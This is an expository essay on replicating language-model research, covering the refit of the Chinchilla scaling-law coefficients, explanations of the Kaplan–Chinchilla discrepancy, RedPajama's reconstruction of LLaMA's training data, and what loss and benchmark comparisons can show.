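Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-examined the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and had a practical interest in the formula's coefficients. The other two methods show only how to get the lowest loss for a given training budget. The formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, so it can help a developer who wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run. According to the team's online summary, Epoch AI and other researchers had already used the published coefficients to study running costs and carbon emissions.

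DeepMind had not published the losses of its 400 runs, but its paper included a scatter plot of them. Each dot's height shows the model's size, its horizontal position shows the training compute, and its color shows the loss. The PDF stored the plot as a list of shapes with exact coordinates, so Besiroglu and colleagues could convert the file to a text format and read off the position and color of every dot. They recovered 245 runs. The color scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so they had to work out its scale from the positions of the labels.

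They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and used very little text for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula to the other 240 using the procedure in DeepMind's appendix, which runs an optimizer from a grid of initial guesses to minimize the Huber loss, a penalty that keeps a few odd runs from dominating the result.

| Coefficient | Published | Unrounded, from comments in the paper's source file | Refitted |
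|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.456 | 0.513 |

The refitted coefficients remove the conflict between the formula and the other two methods. For a model of Chinchilla's scale, DeepMind's version implies training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted version implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. At Gopher's compute budget, its optimum is roughly 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, very close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that DeepMind chose. The mismatch therefore probably did not come from the curve in the data that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed.

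DeepMind's confidence intervals were also suspicious. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to random samples of their runs and reported that the middle 80% of the results for a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Their own estimate, 0.46, falls outside this interval. When Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 4,000 random samples of the recovered runs, they got a standard error of 0.018, which corresponds to an interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider than DeepMind's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making it 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as many. That is 240 × 2,500, or 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. (Using the less rounded width of 0.046 brings the total down to about half a million, which makes no difference to the argument.)

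Besiroglu and colleagues identified two causes after they had published the first version of their paper.

The first was rounding. DeepMind printed β as 0.28, but a comment in the paper's source file gives 0.2849. Because β is the exponent on the amount of training text, this small difference makes the data penalty about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The rounding causes most of the visible misfit between the published formula and the recovered runs.

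The other cause was a mistake in the fitting. DeepMind's code averaged the penalty over all the runs instead of adding it up. This made the value the optimizer was minimizing hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it found the best fit. It also stopped early on each random sample, leaving the coefficients close to their starting values. The samples therefore gave nearly identical answers, which explains the tiny confidence intervals. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed the error on Twitter.

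The new coefficients are individually much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose from about 2,000 to about 12,500. The recommended ratio changed much less, to 25.6 tokens per parameter. The data therefore support a ratio of around 20 much better than any particular value of B.

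### An outside check of the recovered data

*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), an outside critic's post on the blog Shape of Code, checked Besiroglu and colleagues' data by extracting the same dots directly from the PDF. The compute values agreed to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The critic traced the difference to the vertical axis, where Besiroglu and colleagues had used five reference heights to convert positions on the page into model sizes. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis should represent equal ratios, but the five heights did not quite fit that rule.

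The critic replaced three of the heights and fitted the formula again. The coefficient A rose from 514.0 in the first version of the Epoch AI paper to 548.5. The other coefficients barely changed, and the error made almost no difference to the conclusions.

The error may also have been smaller than the critic thought. The replacement heights are right only if a dashed line in the plot marks exactly 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu told the critic that the line was more likely at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and the critic then calculated 39.554 billion from another panel of the same figure. The other four reference heights in the original extraction are evenly spaced, at 97.4 units for each factor of ten, which puts the dashed line at 39.55 billion. So the original scale was probably right, and only the label on one line was slightly off.

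### The cheapest model predicted to match GPT-3

GPT-3, which was trained on much less text than the law recommends for its size, illustrates the effect of the new coefficients. They change the estimate of which model would reach the same loss with the least training compute.

With the published coefficients, GPT-3's two penalties are

406.4 / (175 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.061

410.7 / (300 × 10⁹)^0.28 = 0.251

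and the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002. Four fifths of the avoidable loss comes from having too little text, so a smaller model with more text should do as well for less compute.

The cheaper model must have penalties that also add up to 0.312. At the optimum, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, so the size penalty is β/(α + β) of the total, or 0.141, and the data penalty is the remaining 0.171. Solving each one for N and D gives

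N = (406.4 / 0.141)^(1/0.34) ≈ 15 billion parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.171)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.18 trillion tokens

Training this model would take 6ND FLOP, or about 1.06 × 10²³. Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times as much.

With the refitted coefficients, GPT-3's penalties are 0.059 for size and 0.132 for data. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132, or about 2.009. The optimal penalties are now 0.098 and 0.093, which correspond to a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 0.78 trillion tokens.

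| | Published coefficients | Unrounded coefficients | Refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss for GPT-3 | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 |
| Parameters of the cheapest match | 15 billion | 20.5 billion | 41 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.18 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 79 | 52 | 19 |
| Training compute | 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.31 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP |
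| Saving compared with GPT-3 | 3.0 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

All three sets of coefficients predict nearly the same loss for GPT-3, but they give different estimates of the least training compute needed to reach it. The estimated saving falls from about two thirds of GPT-3's compute with the published coefficients to about two fifths. The model that needs the least training compute is also nearly three times larger than the published coefficients suggest, so it would cost more to run after training. Anyone who used the published formula to estimate when other groups could afford to train a model as good as GPT-3 would have predicted too early a date.

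Even the corrected saving is only a rough estimate. The formula describes models trained with DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so 2.009 is the predicted loss for a model of GPT-3's size and training length trained the same way. Nobody has measured it on GPT-3 itself. The estimate is also very sensitive to the target loss. With the refitted coefficients, accepting a loss just 0.01 higher would cut the minimum compute needed by about a quarter.

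### The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues

The corrected formula agrees with the rest of the Chinchilla paper but does not explain why Kaplan and colleagues got such a different answer. Two papers from 2024 investigated the discrepancy using different methods.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) first reproduced the earlier result by training models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then made changes one at a time. The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a public collection of web pages. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

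| Setup | Exponent a | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Following Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 3 trillion parameters |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Tuning the optimizer settings for each size | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute. The omission hardly matters for large models, but in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, the last layer accounts for about 90% of the total compute. Leaving it out therefore greatly understates the compute small models use and distorts the trend from small models to large ones.

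Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which can be more than the best amount of text for a small model on a small budget. These models had to train on extra text to get past the warmup, so the amount of text needed looked too high at small scales and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets grew. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

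The optimizer settings caused trouble for a similar reason. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest runs included only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches allow more updates from the same text, but they need different settings for the learning rate and for how the optimizer smooths out noise.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that Kaplan and colleagues got a different result because they did not match the learning rate's gradual decline to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues also tested this by adding a matched decline after fixing the warmup, and the exponent a moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final setup kept the learning rate constant after warmup and gave 0.497, so the Chinchilla law does not depend on a matched decline, although one does lower the loss. On a second collection of text, the final exponent was 0.518.

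Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They focused on the embedding parameters, the tables that represent the vocabulary and, in some models, token positions. Kaplan and colleagues excluded these tables from their parameter counts, while DeepMind included them. In DeepMind's model designs, the tables make up about half of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, and a negligible share in very large models.

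Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula without embedding parameters and used it to simulate 20 models over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. A line fitted to these simulated results gave a = 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients and 0.74 with DeepMind's unrounded ones. Both are close to the earlier figure of 0.73, although the simulated models obey the Chinchilla law exactly. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

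DeepMind's faulty coefficients give a value closer to 0.73 than the corrected ones do. A calculation with worse inputs can therefore match a known result almost exactly, so a close match is weak evidence that every step behind it is right.

Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to the way of counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of the gap to it. Part of the reason may be that they started from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then calculated that it would have been 0.73 with better batch sizes. Porian and colleagues began with a setup that gave something near 0.88, so they had more to explain. Pearce and Song tried to explain only the 0.73, and they acknowledge that they were looking for the main cause and that other differences between the studies probably matter too.

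### How well the law has held up since

Later work has found more problems in the Chinchilla paper, and some of them affect anyone who fits a scaling law.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) checked the parameter counts of 50 model designs, using the number of layers and the width that DeepMind lists for each. A standard formula gives a different count from DeepMind's for all 50, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. Counting five blocks of weights in each attention layer instead of four makes 44 of the 50 match. It is unclear which count is correct, but the main result holds with any of the three, since the fitted scaling law still gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

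Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding the same amount to every count made the ratio rise or fall with scale, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. This fits Pearce and Song's finding, since leaving out the embedding tables also affects small models most.

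The fixed-compute method also has a weakness. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to noise-free losses generated from DeepMind's formula. The method got the exponent right but misestimated the best amount of text by a constant factor. Unless α and β are equal, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. For DeepMind's coefficients, the error is only about 4% when the tested sizes range from one sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it.

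Errors can be larger in real experiments, because researchers do not know the best size in advance and may test a range that is off center. When Czech and colleagues applied the method to published results for Meta's Llama 3 models, the recommended amount of training text was about 60% higher than with a direct fit of the formula. If the direct fit is correct, they estimate that following this recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, worth about $1.4 million. These errors also matter for the Epoch AI analysis, because Besiroglu and colleagues had treated agreement with the fixed-compute method as a sign that their refit was right. Their α and β are nearly equal, so the parabola itself should cause little error, but off-center testing could still have affected DeepMind's results.

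The most serious doubts concern predictions far beyond the measured range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to four sets of training runs, including the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They then found many other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest measured compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The usual procedure had also missed the best possible fit in all four cases, with a penalty 2% to 180% above the minimum, so an optimizer can stop at an inferior answer even without DeepMind's averaging mistake.

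GPT-3's training compute is about 100 times the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments, so the example above relies on the same kind of extrapolation. The predictions for GPT-3 and for the model that matches it with less compute come from the same curve, so some of the error probably cancels out. Still, the 1.6-fold saving in compute is a central estimate with a wide margin on both sides. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also becomes uncertain at large scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

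### What outsiders can establish without the original

Without training any language models, Besiroglu and colleagues showed that a published calculation was wrong. They were lucky in what DeepMind had left available. If DeepMind had saved its scatter plot as an ordinary image, the exact coordinates would have been lost. The unrounded coefficients survived only in comments that most readers never see. The recovered data could show that DeepMind's fit was poor, but confirming why required a reply from one of DeepMind's authors. Such errors are harder to correct when a developer publishes figures without recoverable data or doesn't answer questions.

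Other researchers have tested the finding with new training runs. Porian and colleagues got nearly the same exponent as DeepMind with their own code and public text, so the result does not depend on DeepMind's private data. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek also confirmed it, though DeepSeek found that better text favors larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. The rule that model size and the amount of training text should grow together is therefore much better supported than the values of A, B and E, which anyone using different text would have to estimate again.

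Outsiders have not yet tested the Chinchilla model itself. The largest model that Porian and colleagues trained has about 1/78 as many parameters as Chinchilla, and the law predicts loss, not exam scores. Chinchilla's MMLU score could depend heavily on the books and web pages in DeepMind's private collection, and no test of the law so far would have revealed this.

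## Rebuilding from an incomplete description

Tests of the Chinchilla law could use almost any text, because a scaling law should hold for more than one dataset. But someone copying a model needs particular web pages, filters and settings, and has to choose any that the developer's description leaves out.

LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, is a good case for studying these choices. Meta shared the weights with researchers but kept the training data private. Outsiders could therefore run the same tests on a replica and the original, which they cannot do with Chinchilla. Many later models came out on similar terms. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as examples, and says that few projects also release their data and training logs.

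In April 2023, the company Together AI and its research partners released RedPajama-V1, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens built to match Meta's description of LLaMA's training data. Meta had described each of the data's seven sources in about one paragraph. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) records where those paragraphs fell short and how the team handled the gaps.

### The seven sources

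The token counts below, in billions, are the ones that Together AI published with the dataset.

| Source | What Meta left out | What the RedPajama team did | LLaMA | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which five snapshots, how the quality classifier worked, where the cut-off lay | Chose five snapshots, trained a new classifier, set the cut-off to match LLaMA's size | 852 | 878 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | Little | Used the public English version | 190 | 175 |
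| GitHub code | The rules for removing low-quality files | Wrote new rules | 100 | 59 |
| Books | How to remove duplicates | Removed near-duplicates with a method called SimHash | 25 | 26 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | Little | Cleaned the source files in a similar way | 33 | 28 |
| Wikipedia | The exact copy | Used the copy of 20 March 2023 | 25 | 24 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | Little | Used the 28 largest sites, as Meta did, and paired questions with answers | 27 | 20 |

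Common Crawl makes up over two thirds of both datasets and required the most guesswork. Meta had processed its web pages with CCNet, a public program that removes duplicates and sorts pages into three groups by how closely their wording resembles Wikipedia's. For RedPajama, Weber and colleagues kept the two groups with wording closest to Wikipedia's. Meta had then filtered the pages again with a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references, but gave no details of it, so Weber and colleagues built their own. They collected 38 million links from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages, and trained a simple classifier that scores each page based on single words. They dropped every page that scored below 0.25.

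They chose 0.25 because it left about as much text as Meta had reported. This was a reasonable use of the only relevant number they had, but it means the close match in size is no evidence of a match in content. Two classifiers that each keep half of the same set of pages could keep the same half or have no page in common, and the token counts could be equal either way.

The choice of snapshots is harder to defend because it conflicts with the dates Meta gave. Meta did not name its five snapshots but said they came from 2017 to 2020. Weber and colleagues used one from each year from 2019 to 2023, so three of the five fall outside that range. They describe each as the first snapshot of its year, but the one for 2019 is labelled 2019-30, which means week 30, in July. They also used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, although Meta had dated its copies to between June and August 2022.

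For code, Meta disclosed which software licenses it accepted but described its quality filter only as a set of heuristics. The RedPajama team removed any file with a line of more than 1,000 characters, an average line length above 100 characters, or fewer than 25% letters and digits. It also removed files with too few letters per token and files whose type was not on an approved list. The resulting collection is 41% smaller than Meta's, by far the biggest mismatch in size. A replica can still train on a similar proportion of code, though drawn from a narrower selection, because code makes up 4.9% of RedPajama and Meta reported that it supplied 4.5% of LLaMA's training mix.

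RedPajama's book data changed after the release. Meta had used Books3, a collection of pirated books inside the Pile, along with public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. The RedPajama team at first included Books3 too, then took it down because of copyright. The 2024 paper repeats the original announcement's count of 26 billion tokens, which apparently still includes the missing books. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the Pile also went offline after criticism of its copyrighted books, and that a new collection of public-domain and openly licensed text replaced it. A team starting today would therefore find this part of Meta's recipe harder to follow than a team in April 2023 would have, even though Meta named the source.

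### Training a model on the reconstructed data

The team trained models on the data to test its quality, which similar token counts could not establish. The larger model, RedPajama-INCITE-7B, has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, the same number as LLaMA-7B. Weber and colleagues compared the two models' average scores on 16 tests from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford collection. LLaMA-7B averaged 47.2 and the replica 43.1.

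Weber and colleagues say that their replica falls behind only on tasks that compare the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers, and that it does about as well as its rivals when it writes out an answer. Their detailed scores partly support this. The replica trails LLaMA by an average of 9.8 points on the four probability tasks and 2.2 points on the other twelve, although it beats LLaMA on two of those twelve.

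Both models average 68.8 on a second set of tests, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, but the averages probably mix two scoring methods. On a set of easy science questions, LLaMA scored 52.5 and the replica 69.2. Another team measured LLaMA at 68 on the same questions with one method and 52 with another. Without those questions, LLaMA leads by 2.4 points.

Weber and colleagues suspect that the HELM gap came from the reconstructed data and the number formats their hardware supported. They trained on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose graphics processors were a generation or two older than those most developers were using and supported the 16-bit format FP16 but not the newer bf16. FP16 stores more significant digits than bf16 but covers a narrower range, so the problem is range, although researchers often describe it as precision. FP16 cannot hold a number above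 65,504, and it rounds very small numbers to zero, which is a serious problem when many of the corrections to the weights are tiny.

The usual remedy is loss scaling, in which the software multiplies the loss by a large number before calculating the corrections, so that they don't vanish, and then divides the corrections by the same number. Weber and colleagues used this method and also lowered the peak learning rate to 0.00012, below the one Meta reported. They acknowledge that the lower rate may have affected how well the model learned.

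Another difference, which they do not list among the causes, is that the team gave its 7B model the architecture and tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. Together AI's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) describes the model as an attempt to follow LLaMA's recipe "as closely as possible," but the company also wanted to find out whether RedPajama was better training data than the Pile. Copying a model trained on the Pile made sense for that comparison.

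Even that comparison was hard to interpret. According to Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), the new model was about as good as Pythia-7B after 300 billion tokens, the full length of Pythia's training. At 440 billion tokens it was ahead, scoring 41.6 on HELM against Pythia's 40.0. But the new model's learning rate was still high, since it was due to fall gradually until 1 trillion tokens, and a model usually improves as the rate falls. The tie at 300 billion tokens therefore probably understates the quality of the new data, while the later lead comes partly from longer training.

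### Separating the causes of the gap

The 4.1-point gap to LLaMA is a single measurement with at least four possible contributions:

4.1 = data + number format and learning rate + architecture and tokenizer + chance

Any values that add up to 4.1 fit the result equally well, and some could be negative. RedPajama might add a point relative to Meta's data while the other differences subtract five. The effects might also depend on one another, for example if some kinds of text make training in FP16 less stable. Repeating the experiment would help estimate the effect of chance, but it would not separate the other three effects.

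A team can isolate one cause by training two models that differ in only one respect. To isolate the number format, it would train the same network on RedPajama once in FP16 and once in bf16. To isolate the data, it would train the same network once on RedPajama and once on Meta's original text, which only Meta can do.

OpenLLaMA comes closest to a second experiment. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at the University of California, Berkeley trained it on 1 trillion tokens of RedPajama, using Google's TPUs instead of Summit. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* gives the dataset as the only difference from LLaMA, with the same architecture, learning-rate schedule and optimizer, but the developers also trained a new tokenizer from scratch and used different hardware and software. If OpenLLaMA matched LLaMA, that would suggest that RedPajama is an adequate substitute for the original data and that the problem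 lay in how the INCITE model was trained.

OpenLLaMA-7B averages 0.55 on 21 measures from the evaluation harness and LLaMA-7B averages 0.53, but two odd results account for the whole lead. One is on a version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. LLaMA scores 0.36 on it and OpenLLaMA 0.63, although the two are within a point of each other when the harness adjusts for the length of each answer. The other is on the set of easy science questions that also distorted the RedPajama results. Without these two results, both models average 0.54.

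A tie would still count in the data's favor, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. On the four measures that both teams' tables report without obviously strange entries, the INCITE model trails LLaMA by an average of 3.8 points and OpenLLaMA trails it by 1.5. Yet OpenLLaMA's own scores average only 0.7 points higher than the INCITE model's. The rest of the difference between the two gaps arises because LLaMA scored 1.5 points lower when the OpenLLaMA team tested it than when the RedPajama team did. The weights were the same, so the testing must have differed, and a lower score for the original makes any replica look closer to it.

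Geng and Liu also left out two tasks on which OpenLLaMA did so well that they suspect the training data contained the answers. If RedPajama contains other test questions too, inflated scores could be hiding a weakness in the data. OpenLLaMA also differs from the INCITE model in architecture, tokenizer, learning rate and hardware, so even if it were clearly better, the comparison could not show which of these mattered. OpenLLaMA's results make it less likely that the reconstructed data caused most of the gap, but they do little to identify what did. OpenLLaMA also has no published HELM score to compare with the 4.1 points.

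### Knowledge that papers leave out

The gaps in the LLaMA paper are easy to see because readers know to look for the missing details, such as file names. But much of the work of training a large model is reacting to problems, and developers rarely write this down. Meta did so for OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's notes, including a full logbook kept by the engineers who looked after the run.

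The run used 992 graphics processors over about two months. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. The engineers also took over 100 machines out of service. For a manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and continued from the last saved copy of the model. Without interruptions, the computation would have taken about 34 days at the highest speed the team reached.

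The loss also diverged several times, shooting up instead of continuing to fall. The engineers recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate. They learned to pick a copy from before the warning signs, when the loss-scaling factor was still at least 1 and the signals in the last layer would shrink after the restart instead of growing. Early in the run, they also lowered the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. Some of their other ideas failed, including a simpler optimizer, which they abandoned when progress stalled.

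A learning-rate graph from this run would be of limited use in repeating it. Another run with a different random seed would probably diverge at different points, so changes copied at the same steps would come at the wrong times. The useful part of the record is how the engineers decided what to do. The GPT-3 paper includes a planned learning-rate schedule but no comparable history, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's engineers kept to the plan.

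Sociologists have studied the same difficulty in laboratory physics. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. The TEA laser was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one could make the simpler version in a few days. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't. Yet none of the scientists built one from written sources alone. All those who succeeded had personal contact with someone who had a working laser, and talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help.

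Collins explained this by tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi for what people know how to do but have not put into words. In a later study, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, divided it into five kinds, and most of them have counterparts in model training:

- Concealed knowledge is what the first group keeps secret or has no space to print. Meta's choice of web snapshots belongs here.
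- Mismatched salience occurs when the two groups pay attention to different details, so that one does not think to explain what the other does not think to ask. A developer might regard a classifier's cut-off as trivial.
- Ostensive knowledge is easy to show and hard to describe, such as what a loss curve looks like shortly before it diverges.
- Unrecognized knowledge is something the first group does without realizing that it matters. The averaging step that spoiled DeepMind's fit of the Chinchilla formula is an example of an unrecognized mistake.
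- Uncognized knowledge covers abilities that people cannot explain at all, such as speaking their native language grammatically.

Collins's 2001 case concerned how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after it is set ringing. Physicists in Moscow had reported very long times for about 20 years, but nobody in the West could reproduce them, and some Western scientists doubted the results. A team in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after visits in both directions and a second week of work with a physicist from Moscow. Until then, the failures could have meant either that the results were wrong or that the Western teams lacked a skill. A failed attempt to copy Chinchilla would leave the same doubt. The doubt does not arise with LLaMA, because anyone with the weights can check that the original performs as well as Meta reported.

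Replicating a language model is easier than replicating a laser in one way and harder in another. Training is mostly software, so a team that publishes its code passes on thousands of small decisions without having to describe them. The RedPajama team benefited from this when it used EleutherAI's training code. It still needed people's help, because Summit's unusual main processors could not run standard versions of the software. Members of the team had to rebuild it, and Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI adapted the training code for the machine. Trial and error is harder with language models, however. A physicist whose laser failed could adjust it and try again the same afternoon, but few groups can afford to learn this way with 3,072 graphics processors, and almost none can at GPT-3's scale.

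Some of this knowledge has since become routine, as Collins would predict. He observed that scientists learn to explain what they once did by habit, and that equipment makers eventually build the skill into the equipment. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and automatic systems handled 99% of the recoveries. By August 2026, a training program for supercomputer users covered failures and automatic restarts in Foreman's talk *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026). A new group can now learn from a course much of what Meta's engineers had to work out during the OPT run.

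### Inferring undisclosed facts from outside

A replicator can sometimes work out a missing detail from the model's behavior instead of guessing. When OpenAI began selling access to its models, it offered Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without stating their sizes. In 2021, EleutherAI ran all four on several benchmarks and looked for the closest match to each among the eight GPT-3 models whose scores OpenAI had published. The table gives the percentage scores on two of the benchmarks, with the API model first and the matching GPT-3 model second.

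| API model | Closest GPT-3 model | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million parameters | 43.4 / 43.6 | 51.6 / 54.3 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 54.5 / 54.7 | 62.4 / 63.6 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5 / 67.4 | 68.5 / 70.3 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 78.1 / 78.9 | 74.8 / 76.2 |

The matches are close, and EleutherAI called them suggestive but not ironclad. All four API models score one to three points too low on LAMBADA, apparently because the two organizations ran the test slightly differently. EleutherAI had warned about such differences, and that OpenAI might be continually fine-tuning the models it sold.

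The estimate also assumes that OpenAI was selling models from the published series, which the scores cannot confirm. Without that assumption, Davinci's size is much less certain. The series has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and scores rise slowly over that range. If they rise in proportion to the logarithm of the size, Davinci's LAMBADA accuracy corresponds to about 65 billion parameters, its score on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning) to 94 billion, its HellaSwag score to 135 billion, and its score on Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) to 175 billion. The 175 billion figure is convincing mainly because OpenAI was known to have a model of exactly that size.

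The method also assumes that the unknown model was trained in the same way as the reference models. Chinchilla beats GPT-3 on MMLU with only 70 billion parameters, so estimating its size from GPT-3's scores would give a number far too high. The method is therefore nearly useless for current proprietary models, because their developers publish no comparable series. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* instead estimates the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its price and how fast it produces text. The estimate of around 200 billion parameters could easily be wrong by a factor of two, partly because it requires a guess at OpenAI's profit margin.

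Researchers have also tried to infer training data from a model's tokenizer. Many tokenizers start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore contains information about that sample. If pairs typical of code come early, the sample contained a lot of code. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applied this idea to LLaMA and estimated that 23.1% of the sample came from books and 11.3% from the web. Meta had reported that LLaMA's training data was 4.5% books and 82% web pages from Common Crawl and C4.

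Meta may still have reported its data accurately, because a developer can build the tokenizer from one mixture and train the model on another. Meta evidently did so with Llama 3. The same method indicates that non-English text made up 48.5% of the sample used to extend that model's vocabulary, while Meta put it at a little over 5% of the training data. A replicator who assumed that LLaMA's training data had the same mixture as its tokenizer's would have used about five times too many books. The method does give a good estimate of what text to use for building a matching tokenizer, which Meta left out.

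### How to report the gaps

Replicators always have to fill some gaps with guesses, and readers can judge the result only if they know those guesses. A replication report should therefore list every gap in the original description, the team's choice for filling it, and whether the team tested the effect of that choice. Weber and colleagues list the gaps and choices for most of their data in an appendix, which is more than most developers do. They do not report tests of how individual choices affected their model.

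The list should also include departures, where the developer disclosed a detail and the replicator did something else. The RedPajama list should therefore include the post-2020 web snapshots, the removal of Books3, the Pythia architecture and the lower learning rate. It should also cover the training code. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, praises the documentation of RedPajama's data but found the training code harder to locate and sparsely documented, so anyone rebuilding the INCITE models could face new gaps.

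Testing every choice at full scale would cost too much, but small models can show which ones are worth worrying about. For their second dataset, RedPajama-V2, Weber and colleagues trained models of 468 million parameters on differently filtered web pages and compared their scores. The team could test the 0.25 cut-off the same way, by training one small model with that value and others with a stricter and a looser one, then reporting how far the scores move. If the scores hardly change, the missing number probably matters little, though a larger model could still be more sensitive to it. If they change by several points, the cut-off could account for much of the gap to LLaMA, and the team should say so next to the headline score.

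## What loss and benchmark scores show

Replicators usually judge how close they have come to the original model by comparing loss or benchmark scores. Loss is the more precise measure, but outsiders often cannot get it for the original. Benchmark scores are easy to find, but they depend heavily on how the tests are run.

### Comparing losses

Two losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, because some text is much easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues tracked OPT-175B's loss on about 200 megabytes held back from their training data. OpenAI measured its published GPT-3 losses on different text, so comparing the two models' losses cannot show which model predicts better.

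The tokenizer causes a further problem. Suppose one model's tokens average 4.0 bytes of text and its loss is 2.00 per token, while another's tokens average 4.4 bytes and its loss is 2.20. The second model seems worse by 10%, but it has more text to predict in each token, and both models have a loss of 0.50 per byte. The usual correction is

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

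which gives 0.72 for both models. OPT-175B uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3, so a comparison between those two on shared text would not need the correction.

To measure the original model's loss, an outsider needs the probabilities the model assigns to text the outsider chooses. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities, and some APIs have returned them. Otherwise, the outsider has to rely on whatever the developer published.

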